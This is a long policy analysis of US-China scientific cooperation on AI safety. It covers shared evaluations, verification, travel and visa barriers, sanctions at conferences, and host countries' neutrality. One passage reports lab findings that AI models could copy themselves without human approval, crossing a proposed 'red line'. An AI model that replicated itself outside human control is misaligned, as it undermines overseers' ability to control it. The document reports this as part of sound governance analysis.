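Both Singapore editions use the phrase "areas of mutual interest" for safety work that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves, and both cite *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) in support. That paper examines the risks of cooperation between rivals. Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann helped to write it and both Singapore texts, so the citation is not independent support.

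Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of AI safety work against four dangers: the work could make AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage.

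| Area | More capable AI in general | Rival catches up | Exposed secrets | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

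Verification scores well because it confirms an existing claim. For example, checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset reveals less than trying to discover what data it used. Rivals can also agree beforehand on what an inspector may see, as the Open Skies Treaty did when it limited the resolution of cameras on surveillance flights. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner who helped design a verification system could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying people who find flaws.

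Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for when a company should report one. They carry little risk because they mostly record what all the parties already know. Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. For example, a computing centre for safety research could also be used to train a dangerous model. Evaluations can reveal specialist knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, and methods for getting the best performance out of a model.

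These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the paper doesn't estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area. That omission matters most for protocols, because participants may also learn the least from work that only records common knowledge.

The ratings also fit the Singapore texts less well than the citations suggest. Both editions list some risk evaluations as areas of mutual interest, and the 2026 contributors call better tests of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest. But two governments can both want good tests and still have strong reasons not to build them together, and Bucknall and colleagues place evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation, especially those concerning cyberattacks or biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

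### A shared test for dangerous capabilities

If American and Chinese experts built a joint test of whether an AI model could help someone attack a power grid, the test would add little to what AI can do in general, although developers often train their models to do well on prominent tests.

Joint testing could do more to help whichever country was behind. Testers need to find out the most a model can do, and the methods they use can also improve it. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their systems. A country that learned a new method like this from its partner could use it in its own models. Anyone trying to build an attack tool could also use the test to check whether they were making progress.

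The biggest concern is that secrets could be exposed. Experts who wrote realistic tasks would have to draw on what they knew about the weaknesses of real grids, possibly their own. If the two sides tested each other's models directly, each would also need access that it could misuse.

The two countries could avoid most of these risks by sharing less. Each would write its own secret tasks, test its own developers' models, and tell the other only the results. They would agree in advance on how many attempts a model gets, what tools it can use, and what score counts as dangerous. This would turn the joint evaluation into a shared protocol, the area with the lowest risk ratings. The London statement similarly asks each leading country to develop its own tests.

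Separate tests create a different problem, because one may be harder than the other. Suppose both countries agree to delay any model that completes at least half of the tasks on their own test. A model that completes 60% of the American tasks but 35% of the Chinese ones would be delayed in the United States but could go on sale in China. The countries could detect such a mismatch by running both tests on the same open-weight model and comparing scores, without showing each other any tasks.

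Each government would still have to believe the scores that the other reported. The 2026 Singapore text describes an ideal arrangement in which testers cannot see inside a model and developers cannot see which tests are being run. The text presents such secure testing as possible, but much of the engineering remains to be done. Research on it would be useful to both governments even if they never agreed on a threshold.

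### The case for staying technical

All four founders of IDAIS sat on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore exchange, which took place a month after the London dialogue. In London they signed a demand for a legal compact. In Singapore they oversaw a text that asks policymakers for more transparency and better reporting from developers, but not for a treaty or legal compact. They are unlikely to have changed their minds in four weeks, so the difference probably comes from the format and the guest list. This is good evidence that a convener affects what participants put in writing, although the scientists helped IMDA choose the format.

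The technical format makes it easier for people to take part. An employee of Alibaba or Microsoft can contribute to a list of research problems with little risk to the company, but would find it much harder to sign a demand for new laws. Governments have found even mild political language difficult to accept, and the United States refused to sign the statement in Paris.

The Singapore text is described as technical, but it includes some political opinion. Its 2026 contributors write that treating AI as an adversarial race between global powers serves no nation's people, which is a criticism of both the American and Chinese governments' policies. The listed contributors include staff of competing American and Chinese companies.

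Supporters also hope that technical meetings will create a shared vocabulary. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials call the 2025 text a common language for international collaboration. Its glossary defines artificial general intelligence, for example, as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. The contributors specified that these definitions apply only within the document.

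Even closely related texts use the same word differently. In the Singapore glossary, "verification" means showing that a system meets its specification. Bucknall and colleagues also use it to mean checking whether a country is keeping an international agreement, for instance by inspecting its data centres. A Chinese official who agrees to research on "verification" in the first sense has not agreed to inspections. Written definitions can prevent such misunderstandings, but only if negotiators use them.

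The evidence for lasting contacts is stronger. All eight members of the committee that planned the 2025 exchange served again in 2026. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists 19 people for the Ditchley Park statement, and ten of them contributed to the first Singapore text 18 months later. Contacts have also continued between the large meetings. In March 2026, according to Tsinghua University, the organisers of IDAIS visited its College of Artificial Intelligence for a joint seminar on safety. But because so many of the same people sign the statements, they count for less than they would if independent groups had reached the same conclusion.

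The political scientist Peter Haas described in 1992 how such contacts can affect policy. Governments turn to experts for help with technical problems they don't understand. If experts in several countries agree on a problem's causes, on what counts as evidence and on what to do, their governments may adopt similar policies. Haas called such a group of experts an epistemic community. His best-known case was the effort to clean up the Mediterranean in the 1970s and 1980s. Governments whose marine scientists had gained official posts supported stronger controls.

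The IDAIS scientists largely fit this description, since they agree on the dangers and the remedies. The Singapore contributors fit it less well because they share a list of research problems but, according to the 2026 text, disagree about which problems matter most.

Both groups lack the official influence that Haas thought important, though China's scientists are closer to it. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Beijing supports CnAISDA, its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, mainly to gain a place in international discussions. The leadership's more immediate priority is economic growth through AI. No US federal agency took part in either Singapore exchange.

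Similar wording in official texts is weak evidence that scientists influenced them. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) includes the aim of always keeping AI under human control, a year after the scientists in Shanghai called for this. But the Chinese government had already used almost the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting. The scientists therefore did not introduce this position, though they may have given officials better reasons for it.

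### The case against

A list of research priorities commits nobody to fund the research or use the results. The 2026 contributors accept that developers often have no reason to apply methods that researchers have known for years.

Stronger demands have not worked better so far. Under the Beijing statement of March 2024, no AI system should be able to copy itself without human approval and help. That December, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that existing models could do so in a laboratory setting, in a paper whose title declared that AI had passed the "self-replicating red line". The 2026 Singapore contributors treat such results as early evidence about particular abilities, not as proof that anyone could lose control of today's systems. When the Fudan paper appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks, but these were voluntary,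 and the Beijing statement obliged nobody to act if a model crossed the line.

The red line at least let outsiders see that something the scientists had warned against was happening. Outsiders can't use a research agenda this way, because it doesn't specify what must never happen. The 2026 Singapore text lists defining clear red lines as a subject for further research, two years after the Beijing group proposed five.

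Official meetings have not filled this gap. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies in France and all 193 UN member states were invited to a dialogue in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) treats this series of meetings as evidence that the two countries are moving further apart. While governments remain far apart, a host that excludes policy from its talks gives up less than it would if they were close to an agreement.

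Another objection is that technical agendas can hide political choices. The Geneva experts of 1958 had to decide how small a secret nuclear test their governments could tolerate. AI researchers who set a threshold for "unacceptable" risk face a similar question about how much danger is worth accepting for a model's benefits.

The choice of research topics also affects countries differently. The 2026 Singapore text gives high priority to the dangers of open-weight models. Many Chinese developers release their models this way, and a Chinese vice-minister promoted open-source AI at Bletchley Park. Restrictions on open models would therefore be a greater burden on China than on American companies that keep their best models private. The text also calls for closer attention to the systems that companies use internally before release, which would probably fall more heavily on the leading American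 laboratories, so the priorities do not simply reflect one country's wishes.

Monitoring AI chips is an even clearer example. The 2026 contributors want research on tracking who uses computing power, legally or illegally, partly because it could help verify an international agreement. The same technology could help the US government enforce its export controls. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study of such mechanisms by the American research organisation RAND, and the study's full title refers to exempting items from those controls. Chinese scientists can support the research as a way to verify an agreement and still see why their government might distrust it.

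Bucknall and colleagues warn that shared protocols, which Singapore moved to with its principles for agents, may become more politicised than the other areas because governments and companies use standards to advance their own interests. Protocols may therefore be one of the hardest areas in which to stay neutral, even though they carry the least risk of leaking secrets. A convener can reduce this problem by publishing who proposed each principle and where participants disagreed. The 2026 text mentions disagreements but does not attribute them.

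Finally, safety research can make AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. It can make a model safer, but it also makes it more useful. The 2026 Singapore contributors similarly argue that safer agents will speed up adoption, since doubts about reliability currently hold companies back. A government worried about losing an economic race therefore has a reason not to help a competitor make its AI more reliable.

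Publishing the research reduces this concern between governments because both can use the results, although the country with more chips and engineers may gain more from them. Publication does not solve the problem for cyber defence, which both the London and 2026 Singapore texts treat as urgent. A tool that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find flaws to exploit. If researchers publish it so that neither Washington nor Beijing gains an advantage, criminals can use it too.

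## Travel data: visas, exit limits and who can attend

Three barriers can keep scientists from attending the meetings that produce texts like these. The host country can refuse them a visa. Their own government or employer can refuse to let them leave. Sanctions or export rules can exclude them because of where they work, even if they are free to travel. A host can remove the first barrier but has little control over the other two.

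### Entry rules in the main host countries

The table gives the rules for a short conference visit on an ordinary passport, as they stood in 2025. Waiting times start when the applicant submits a complete application, so they exclude the wait for an appointment.

| Destination | Chinese passport | American passport |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No visa for up to 30 days | No visa |
| Switzerland | Schengen visa, normally decided within 15 days | No visa for up to 90 days |
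| United Kingdom | Visitor visa, usually decided within three weeks | Online travel authorisation, usually within three days |
| India | Visa in advance, waiting time varies | Electronic visa, usually within a few days |
| United States | Visitor visa, usually after an interview, waiting time varies by consulate | Not needed by citizens |

Singapore is the only one of the five that admits both nationalities without a visa. Its exemption for Chinese visitors began in February 2024 under a mutual agreement unrelated to AI. The exemption lets organisers of the scientific exchange replace a Chinese guest two weeks before the meeting, whereas a Swiss or British host would probably have to leave the seat empty.

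Meeting in a third country also spares Americans a trip to China, which some may be reluctant to make. Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan in June 2026. China says he was suspected of breaking its law, while the US government says China was holding him improperly, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report. That same month, the US sent no senior delegates to a meeting of APEC tourism ministers in Macau, complaining of "arbitrary and targeted" treatment over Chinese visas, Dang (2026) reported in *US delegation snubs Apec meeting in Macau*.

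### American visa refusals

Foreign scientists usually need a B visa, which covers business and tourism, to attend a conference in the United States. The US State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate* table for fiscal year 2025 lists a refusal rate of 20.2% for Chinese nationals, down from the 25.4% the department reported for the year before. Judging by these rates, entry became easier for Chinese visitors in a year when the US government was announcing new measures against Chinese students.

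But the rate is a poor guide to a scientist's chances. It combines researchers with tourists and leaves out people too discouraged to apply. It also counts an application as successful if the applicant overcame an initial refusal by the end of the fiscal year, so a researcher invited to a December conference whose visa arrived in March would not appear as a refusal.

Comparing refusal rates between countries can also mislead. The rate for British nationals is 20.4%, almost the same as for Chinese nationals, but most British visitors don't need a visa, so those who apply are an unusual group. The rates for Senegal (74.0%), Kenya (68.2%) and Bangladesh (61.5%) are more informative. An American host that invited guests from poorer countries to AI talks would probably lose a larger share of them than of its Chinese guests.

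The 2025 measures mainly targeted students. On 28 May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". *US to 'Aggressively Revoke' Visas Held by Chinese Students* (Ambrose, 2025) reports that about 277,000 Chinese students were in the country then. A 2020 policy already barred graduate students and visiting researchers with ties to certain institutions linked to the Chinese military. Trump softened the message in August 2025, when he said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

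The United States still issued over a third fewer student visas to Chinese applicants in the summer of 2025 than a year earlier, and nearly two-thirds fewer to Indians, according to Caixin Global's *US Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026). Daily Herald's *Under Trump, legal immigration to U.S. is falling from most countries* reports that non-tourist visas fell 11% across all nationalities in the first eight months of 2025. These figures count visas issued, so they also reflect people's decisions not to apply.

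American student visas can also affect meetings in other countries. A Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley can enter Singapore without a visa but may need a new American one to return, and the Singaporean government can do nothing about that risk.

### How American rules moved meetings in the 1950s

American visa policy has driven scientific meetings abroad before. Laws of 1950 and 1952 excluded foreigners with Communist connections, and consular officials applied them broadly. In 1954 the United States refused a visa to the British physicist Paul Dirac, a Nobel laureate who had been invited to Princeton. Some organisers of international congresses chose cities outside the United States. Canada's easier entry rules helped the first Pugwash conference in 1957.

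The US government also restricted exit. In 1952 it refused a passport to the American chemist Linus Pauling, who wanted to attend a scientific meeting in London. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the State Department had no authority to deny passports because of a citizen's beliefs or associations. Moving a congress to Montreal would have helped Dirac, but Pauling could not have attended one in any country that required a passport. Chinese AI researchers now face both entry and exit restrictions.

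### Permission to leave China

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Advice to avoid one country does not stop people from attending talks in a neutral one, and may even increase attendance there.

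The restrictions that followed apply to travel anywhere abroad. On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that top AI professionals at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel overseas. The restrictions affected startup founders, researchers and executives, among others, but Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* pointed out that Bloomberg's sources did not specify how many people or which jobs.

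By late September, the approval requirement also applied to the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives, even for short trips. The measures were not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether they covered every restricted employee's family, according to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Officials had become more worried about losing people and technology after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI startup, for $2 billion. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the deal. Beijing also planned to add people to the restricted list over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same reporting.

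All of this information comes from anonymous sources, although several of them described similar rules. It also concerns companies more than universities. Chinese authorities have long restricted travel by managers of state companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics, so a professor at Tsinghua may have needed permission to travel even before the recent changes.

Separately, China's regulation on exit and entry, in force since 15 September 2026, lets the commerce ministry and other central authorities impose formal exit bans on citizens who have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The authorities must normally explain the decision in writing, but not if doing so could affect national security. Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), shows that the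 article on technology sets no time limit for such a ban.

Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that the authorities may not ban people from leaving the country solely because of their job or employer. They also distinguish a formal ban, which border officers enforce, from an employer's refusal to approve a trip, which is normally an internal matter. The distinction gives researchers some legal protection, but either measure prevents an invited researcher from attending.

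Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the grounds for a ban "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" and that only actual cases would show outsiders how China uses the power. Timewell (2026), a Japanese consultancy, found no public cases or implementing rules as of 6 November. The regulation may still make people more careful. Song and Guan advise companies to check beforehand what information a traveller will share, and note that even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology.

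The regulation also makes anyone who issues an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy and requires them to help the Chinese authorities verify it. China would struggle to enforce this against a foreign government, but it can refuse to let a traveller leave if the application contains false information. A host that invites a researcher to a "technical workshop" and then holds a private discussion of arms control could therefore cause problems for its guest.

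Approval rules give Beijing some control over who attends. It can let a safety researcher travel and keep the head of model training at home, without publicly rejecting the host's invitation. The restrictions on private companies did not keep Alibaba out of the 2026 Singapore exchange, to which one of its employees contributed. Bloomberg reported the restrictions a week after the exchange, but they had reportedly begun earlier that year. The employee may have had approval, may not have needed it, or may have contributed from China.

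### NeurIPS and the reach of American sanctions

NeurIPS, one of the largest academic AI conferences, has tried to get around visa problems by meeting in several places at once. In 2025 it added a second site in Mexico City to its main one in San Diego, partly because some researchers had trouble getting American visas. For December 2026 it chose Sydney for the main conference, with satellites in Paris and Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026).

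Organisers of workshops at the 2026 conference could state which city they preferred, and nearly all got their first choice. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 48 workshops for Sydney, 28 for Paris and 26 for Atlanta. The acceptance rates imply about 220 proposals for Sydney, which had the advantage of being the main site, and about 110 each for Paris and Atlanta. Atlanta might have been expected to attract more proposals than Paris, given how many AI researchers work in the United States, but the figures don't show whether visas are why it didn't.

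Splitting an event across several sites works for a conference where people mainly present papers. It works less well for a dialogue between rivals, because a Chinese researcher in Mexico City does not meet an American one in San Diego.

NeurIPS is still subject to American law despite its move to Australia, because a foundation based in California runs it. In March 2026 the organisers said they would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named the technology company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those affected. Senior researchers resigned from their roles at the conference, and the China Computer Federation urged scientists to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association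 for Science and Technology accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026).

The organisers reversed the rule after four days. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that they apologised on 27 March and said they had meant to exclude only institutions on a narrower American sanctions list, aimed at drug traffickers and terrorists. Chinese professional bodies had withdrawn funding for scientists to travel to the conference, and some scientists refused to help oversee peer review. In April, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that the fallout had continued despite the apology. The mistake had led to a new barrier on the Chinese side that the organisers could not remove.

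In 2019, the IEEE, an engineering association based in New York, similarly stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. It lifted the restriction within days, after the US Commerce Department clarified its rules. In both cases, an organisation excluded more people than American law required, probably because its staff feared the penalties for a violation more than the anger of Chinese scientists.

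The country where a convener is legally based can therefore matter as much as the venue. IMDA, as a Singaporean agency, does not have to apply American sanctions the way a Californian foundation does. The NeurIPS rule would have excluded Huawei in March, but a Huawei employee was among the contributors to the Singapore exchange in May. American guests must still follow US export rules wherever they meet, but those rules generally don't cover published research, so discussing published safety methods carries little legal risk.

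### American limits on money

The US government does not require its scientists to get permission to leave, but it may soon restrict how they can spend federal research money. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on 29 May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that would stop researchers from spending federal grants on collaboration with certain countries. According to *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (Debevoise, 2026), the rule would extend the Wolf Amendment, which restricts bilateral work with China by NASA and the White House science office, to all federal assistance programmes.

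Scientists can now routinely charge a relevant conference to a federal grant. Another part of the proposal would require the agency to expressly approve any such conference first, according to the Biophysical Society. The society also reads the ban on collaboration as covering multilateral projects, so a meeting in Singapore with Chinese participants might be affected if officials regard writing a joint text as collaboration.

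The budget office received nearly half a million comments on its proposed rule. *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the Washington Post analysed 50,000 of them and found about 88% negative. Congress delayed the rule from October to December, and it was still a proposal on 7 December, when *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) described the objections. In October, *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (CNA, 2026) reported that the Defense Department had placed research-funding restrictions on dozens of Chinese universities.

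These rules would affect university scientists far more than staff of OpenAI or Anthropic, whose employers can pay for their flights. A host can reduce the problem by covering travel costs, but scientists paid partly from federal grants might still need legal advice before agreeing to help write a joint text.

### Planning a guest list

Small barriers add up when a host invites a group. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of ten invited Chinese experts has a 90% chance of getting a visa, an 88% chance of getting permission to leave, and a 95% chance of avoiding sanctions problems. Multiplied together, these give each expert about a 75% chance of arriving. The host can expect about 7.5 of them on average, but if the ten cases are independent, the chance that all ten come is only about 6%.

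Moving the meeting to a country that requires no visa raises each expert's chance of attending to about 84%. The expected number of attendees rises to 8.4 and the chance of a full delegation to 17%. In this example, visa-free entry adds about one guest, and the other two barriers still make some absences likely.

If each invitee has the original 75% chance of attending, a host that needs at least eight of the ten has a 53% chance of getting them. Inviting 13 people raises that chance to 92%. Extra invitations are an easy way to guard against absences, though one side may end up with more seats than planned if everyone arrives.

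Inviting extra people does not protect against refusals if one office in Beijing decides for the whole group. Suppose it approves the entire delegation 75% of the time and otherwise refuses everyone. The expected number of attendees is still 7.5, but the chance that nobody comes rises from about one in a million, when cases are independent, to one in four. Inviting 13 people does not reduce that chance. A host can spread this risk by inviting people from companies, universities and think tanks that answer to different authorities, and by including Chinese experts who already work abroad.

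Absences will also tend to leave academics and policy experts overrepresented, because China has most reason to keep at home the engineers who know most about a company's strongest models. A host could ask a company to send someone suitable instead of inviting a particular person. This makes an absence less likely, but it lets the company or its government decide whom the others will meet.

Attendance figures are an incomplete measure of a meeting's success. A meeting with ten Chinese participants may be more successful than one with 20 if the ten include people who decide how a laboratory tests its models. If hosts published anonymous totals of the reasons invitees did not attend, researchers could distinguish visa problems from refused exit permission or lack of interest.

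### What online attendance can replace

Meeting by video requires no visa or flight, and it works well for presenting results and commenting on drafts. It can also keep a dialogue going between people who already know each other, as it did for the Brookings and Tsinghua teams during the pandemic.

New contacts are harder to make this way. Campos, Leon and McQuillin estimated the effect of a hurricane that forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting at the last minute. The storm had nothing to do with anyone's research, so the cancellation was close to an experiment. It made people who had been due to attend about 16% less likely to write a paper with another would-be attendee. The loss might be greater for Chinese and American AI researchers, who have fewer chances to meet than political scientists in one country.

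Video may also be better for some tasks than others. Brucks and Levav (2022) asked 602 people, working in pairs, to think of creative uses for a product. Pairs who worked by video produced fewer ideas than pairs in the same room, but were no worse at choosing the best one. This suggests that a group could revise an existing list of research priorities online and use its time in person for problems that nobody yet knows how to approach. However, the participants were not rivals and had no reason to hide anything from each other.

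Privacy is a bigger problem for rivals. Anyone on a video call can record it, and calls have no equivalent of the frank conversations over drinks at unofficial dialogues. Technology controls also apply online. Song and Guan list remote access as one way a company might transfer controlled technology abroad, so an engineer who would need to be careful in Singapore must be just as careful on a call from Hangzhou.

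## Comparison of hosts: do bridging roles survive pressure to choose sides?

Even when travel rules allow an invited scientist to come, whether Washington and Beijing still want their people to attend depends partly on how they see the host. The United Kingdom, Singapore and India have moved closer to Washington on technology, and all three signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration on supply chains. Switzerland, the fourth host, was not a member in June 2026, which makes it a useful comparison.

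### Four signs that a host has kept its role

A host has kept its bridging role if American and Chinese delegates both still attend, the delegates are as senior as before, the host still decides whom to invite, and the meeting still ends in a text that both sides accept. All four conditions are needed because a host can protect one by giving up another. For example, it can keep both delegations by removing the substance from the text, or get a strong text by inviting only people who already agree.

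| Sign, 2023–2026 | Singapore | Switzerland | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides attend | Yes in 2025 and 2026, but no US federal agency either time | Yes in 2024, no AI round since | Yes in 2023, no second summit at home | Yes in 2026, its only summit |
| Rank holds | Larger Chinese role, fewer Americans | No second round to compare | No second summit to compare | Both sides less senior than in Paris in 2025 |
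| Host controls the guest list | Yes, with the scientists who plan the exchange | No, each government chose its own delegation | Yes, and it kept China out of one session | Yes |
| Joint text appears | Yes, both years | No | Yes | Yes |

Singapore is the only host that can be compared before and after signing Pax Silica, because no other host has held similar meetings in both periods. India's score on rank compares its summit with one that France hosted. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, where China joined the ministers' session but did not sign their statement. Pax Silica did not exist until 19 months later, so it cannot be the reason China did not sign.

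Nobody outside the governments knows whether Washington or Beijing has ever asked one of these hosts to leave someone off the guest list, and this is the most important gap in the data. Switzerland's score could change in June 2027, when it chooses the guests for its own summit.

### Chip rules and Pax Silica

The United States first put pressure on the hosts by restricting chip exports. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, China and a few others could buy almost none, and most of the world faced a cap. Switzerland was in the capped group, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* described the cap as a threat to choke the country's supply.

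The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect. That month, Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) still described Washington and large American companies as trying to make other countries choose between American and Chinese technology.

| Host | Under the Diffusion Rule | Pax Silica declaration |
|---|---|---|
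| United Kingdom | Exempt from the cap | Signed 12 December 2025 |
| Singapore | Capped | Signed 12 December 2025 |
| India | Capped | Signed 20 February 2026 |
| Switzerland | Capped | Not a member in June 2026 |

Pax Silica offers access instead of threatening to withhold it. In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, the signatories say they will try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology, from minerals to the most advanced models. They complain of overcapacity and dumping, two common Western criticisms of Chinese industry, but don't name China. The Carnegie Endowment noted in March 2026 that the offer carried no licensing requirements yet. It added that the United States has to compete for these partners, because the United Arab Emirates was working with China on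 AI and American officials worried about India's dependence on Chinese technology.

Most of the declaration would make little difference to a country hosting scientific meetings. The exception is a passage on cooperating to enforce each country's policies for protecting sensitive technologies "from undue access, influence, or control". Washington could cite it when asking Singapore to police chip shipments, or perhaps to keep some Chinese companies out of some meetings. There is no public sign that Washington has asked Singapore to keep companies out.

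In February 2025 Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Singapore's government says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls but will not let companies use deception to get round them. Chinese scientists came to the first exchange two months after the charges.

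Singapore also kept its signing low-key. It sent a senior civil servant, Chng Kai Fong, to Washington instead of a minister, and he spoke of using AI for the public good, according to the MDDI statement. Some commentators have drawn bolder conclusions from membership. When the European Union joined in June 2026, the AI strategist Nina Schick wrote in a post quoted by Brussels Report (2026) that this was how the "AI World Order" was being built.

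The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the other members as "trusted allies and partners". The EU's signature now covers most of Switzerland's neighbours. The National also lists Finland and Sweden, which helped draft compromises in the Helsinki process as neutral states and have since joined NATO. If Switzerland stays out, it will increasingly be an exception in Europe.

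A second American-backed text, which 35 countries signed in June 2026, is more relevant to AI safety talks. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), the signatories support "pro-growth" regulation and plan to explore exporting "our AI stack" together. A government that wants to sell American-aligned systems abroad has a commercial interest in how other countries judge Chinese ones, so Beijing could become more suspicious of a host's safety tests than of its promises about minerals.

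### China's own venues

China has held the World AI Conference in Shanghai since 2018 and uses it to present its own plans for governing AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation there in July 2025, warning that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, but none of the four hosts is known to have done so.

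These bodies make it easier for Beijing to abandon a foreign host, because it can now gather scientists and friendly governments at home. But China cannot be a neutral host for its own dispute with the United States, which has not joined the new organisation. So far Beijing has added venues without leaving the existing ones. In the year between Li's proposal and the signing, China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and people from Chinese institutions helped write the second Singapore text.

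Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation, which shows that neither side yet demands exclusive loyalty. That could change if the Shanghai organisation began to set technical standards that conflicted with American ones. A host would then have to decide whose tests to recognise, which would be harder than deciding whose declaration to sign.

### Did signing cost the hosts their Chinese guests?

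Joining an American supply group could erode Beijing's trust in a host. Beijing might conclude that the host shares Washington's interests or depends on American chips, and send a smaller or more junior delegation. Alternatively, great powers may tolerate a useful meeting place whatever its supply ties, as the Soviet Union apparently did with Geneva after the Swiss agreed to restrict strategic exports in 1951.

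In Singapore, the order of events suggests that China tolerated the government's decision to sign the pact. The government signed in December 2025 and was still deciding in late January whether to hold a second exchange, so Chinese participants very probably committed after the signing. Even so, the Chinese share of the people named rose from about 13% in the 2025 text to 18% in the one by Bengio and colleagues, while the American share fell from about 35% to 25%. One would expect the opposite if the pact had made Singapore an American venue.

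India joined the US-led Pax Silica coalition on 20 February 2026, while it was hosting the AI Impact Summit. The American ambassador had announced in January that India would be invited, so the Chinese delegation had advance notice. Ahmad (2026), in *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains*, reported that China opposed the move. A few hours later, Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, listed China among the 88 endorsers of the summit's declaration. If Beijing did object, it kept the objection separate from the summit, though this was easy to do by endorsing a voluntary text.

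Britain's contacts with China grew warmer in the months after it signed Pax Silica, and the Chinese foreign ministry's criticism in November 2026 concerned hacking, not the agreement. Switzerland stayed out of Pax Silica but still did not host a second round of the official AI talks. Staying out was therefore not necessary for keeping Chinese guests, and it was not enough to keep the hosting role.

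This evidence counts only slightly against the erosion view because the pact is so mild. To illustrate with invented figures, an observer might start out thinking the two views equally likely. If alignment does erode trust, there might be a 30% chance that a non-binding declaration would visibly reduce Chinese attendance within five months. If it does not, there might still be a 10% chance of a drop. Seeing no drop should lower the observer's confidence in erosion only from 50% to about 44%. Had Singapore publicly barred Huawei from buying chips, a drop might have been 80% likely under the erosion view, and seeing none would have lowered confidence to about 18%.

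The selection effect weakens the test further, because governments choose when to sign and a careful one would first find out whether Beijing minded. Singapore may have signed because it expected no penalty. If so, its experience is a poor guide to what would happen to a host that Washington pushed into something Beijing strongly disliked.

### The accusations of copying

A dispute between the companies that attend may be a harder test for hosts. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The firms allegedly used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one.

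Alibaba and the leading American developers had all sent staff to the Singapore exchange in May. Such a meeting is an unlikely route for distillation, which requires large numbers of a model's answers. The accusation could still make American companies' lawyers nervous about any contact with the accused firms, and make Chinese firms unwilling to discuss model security when they are the suspected thieves.

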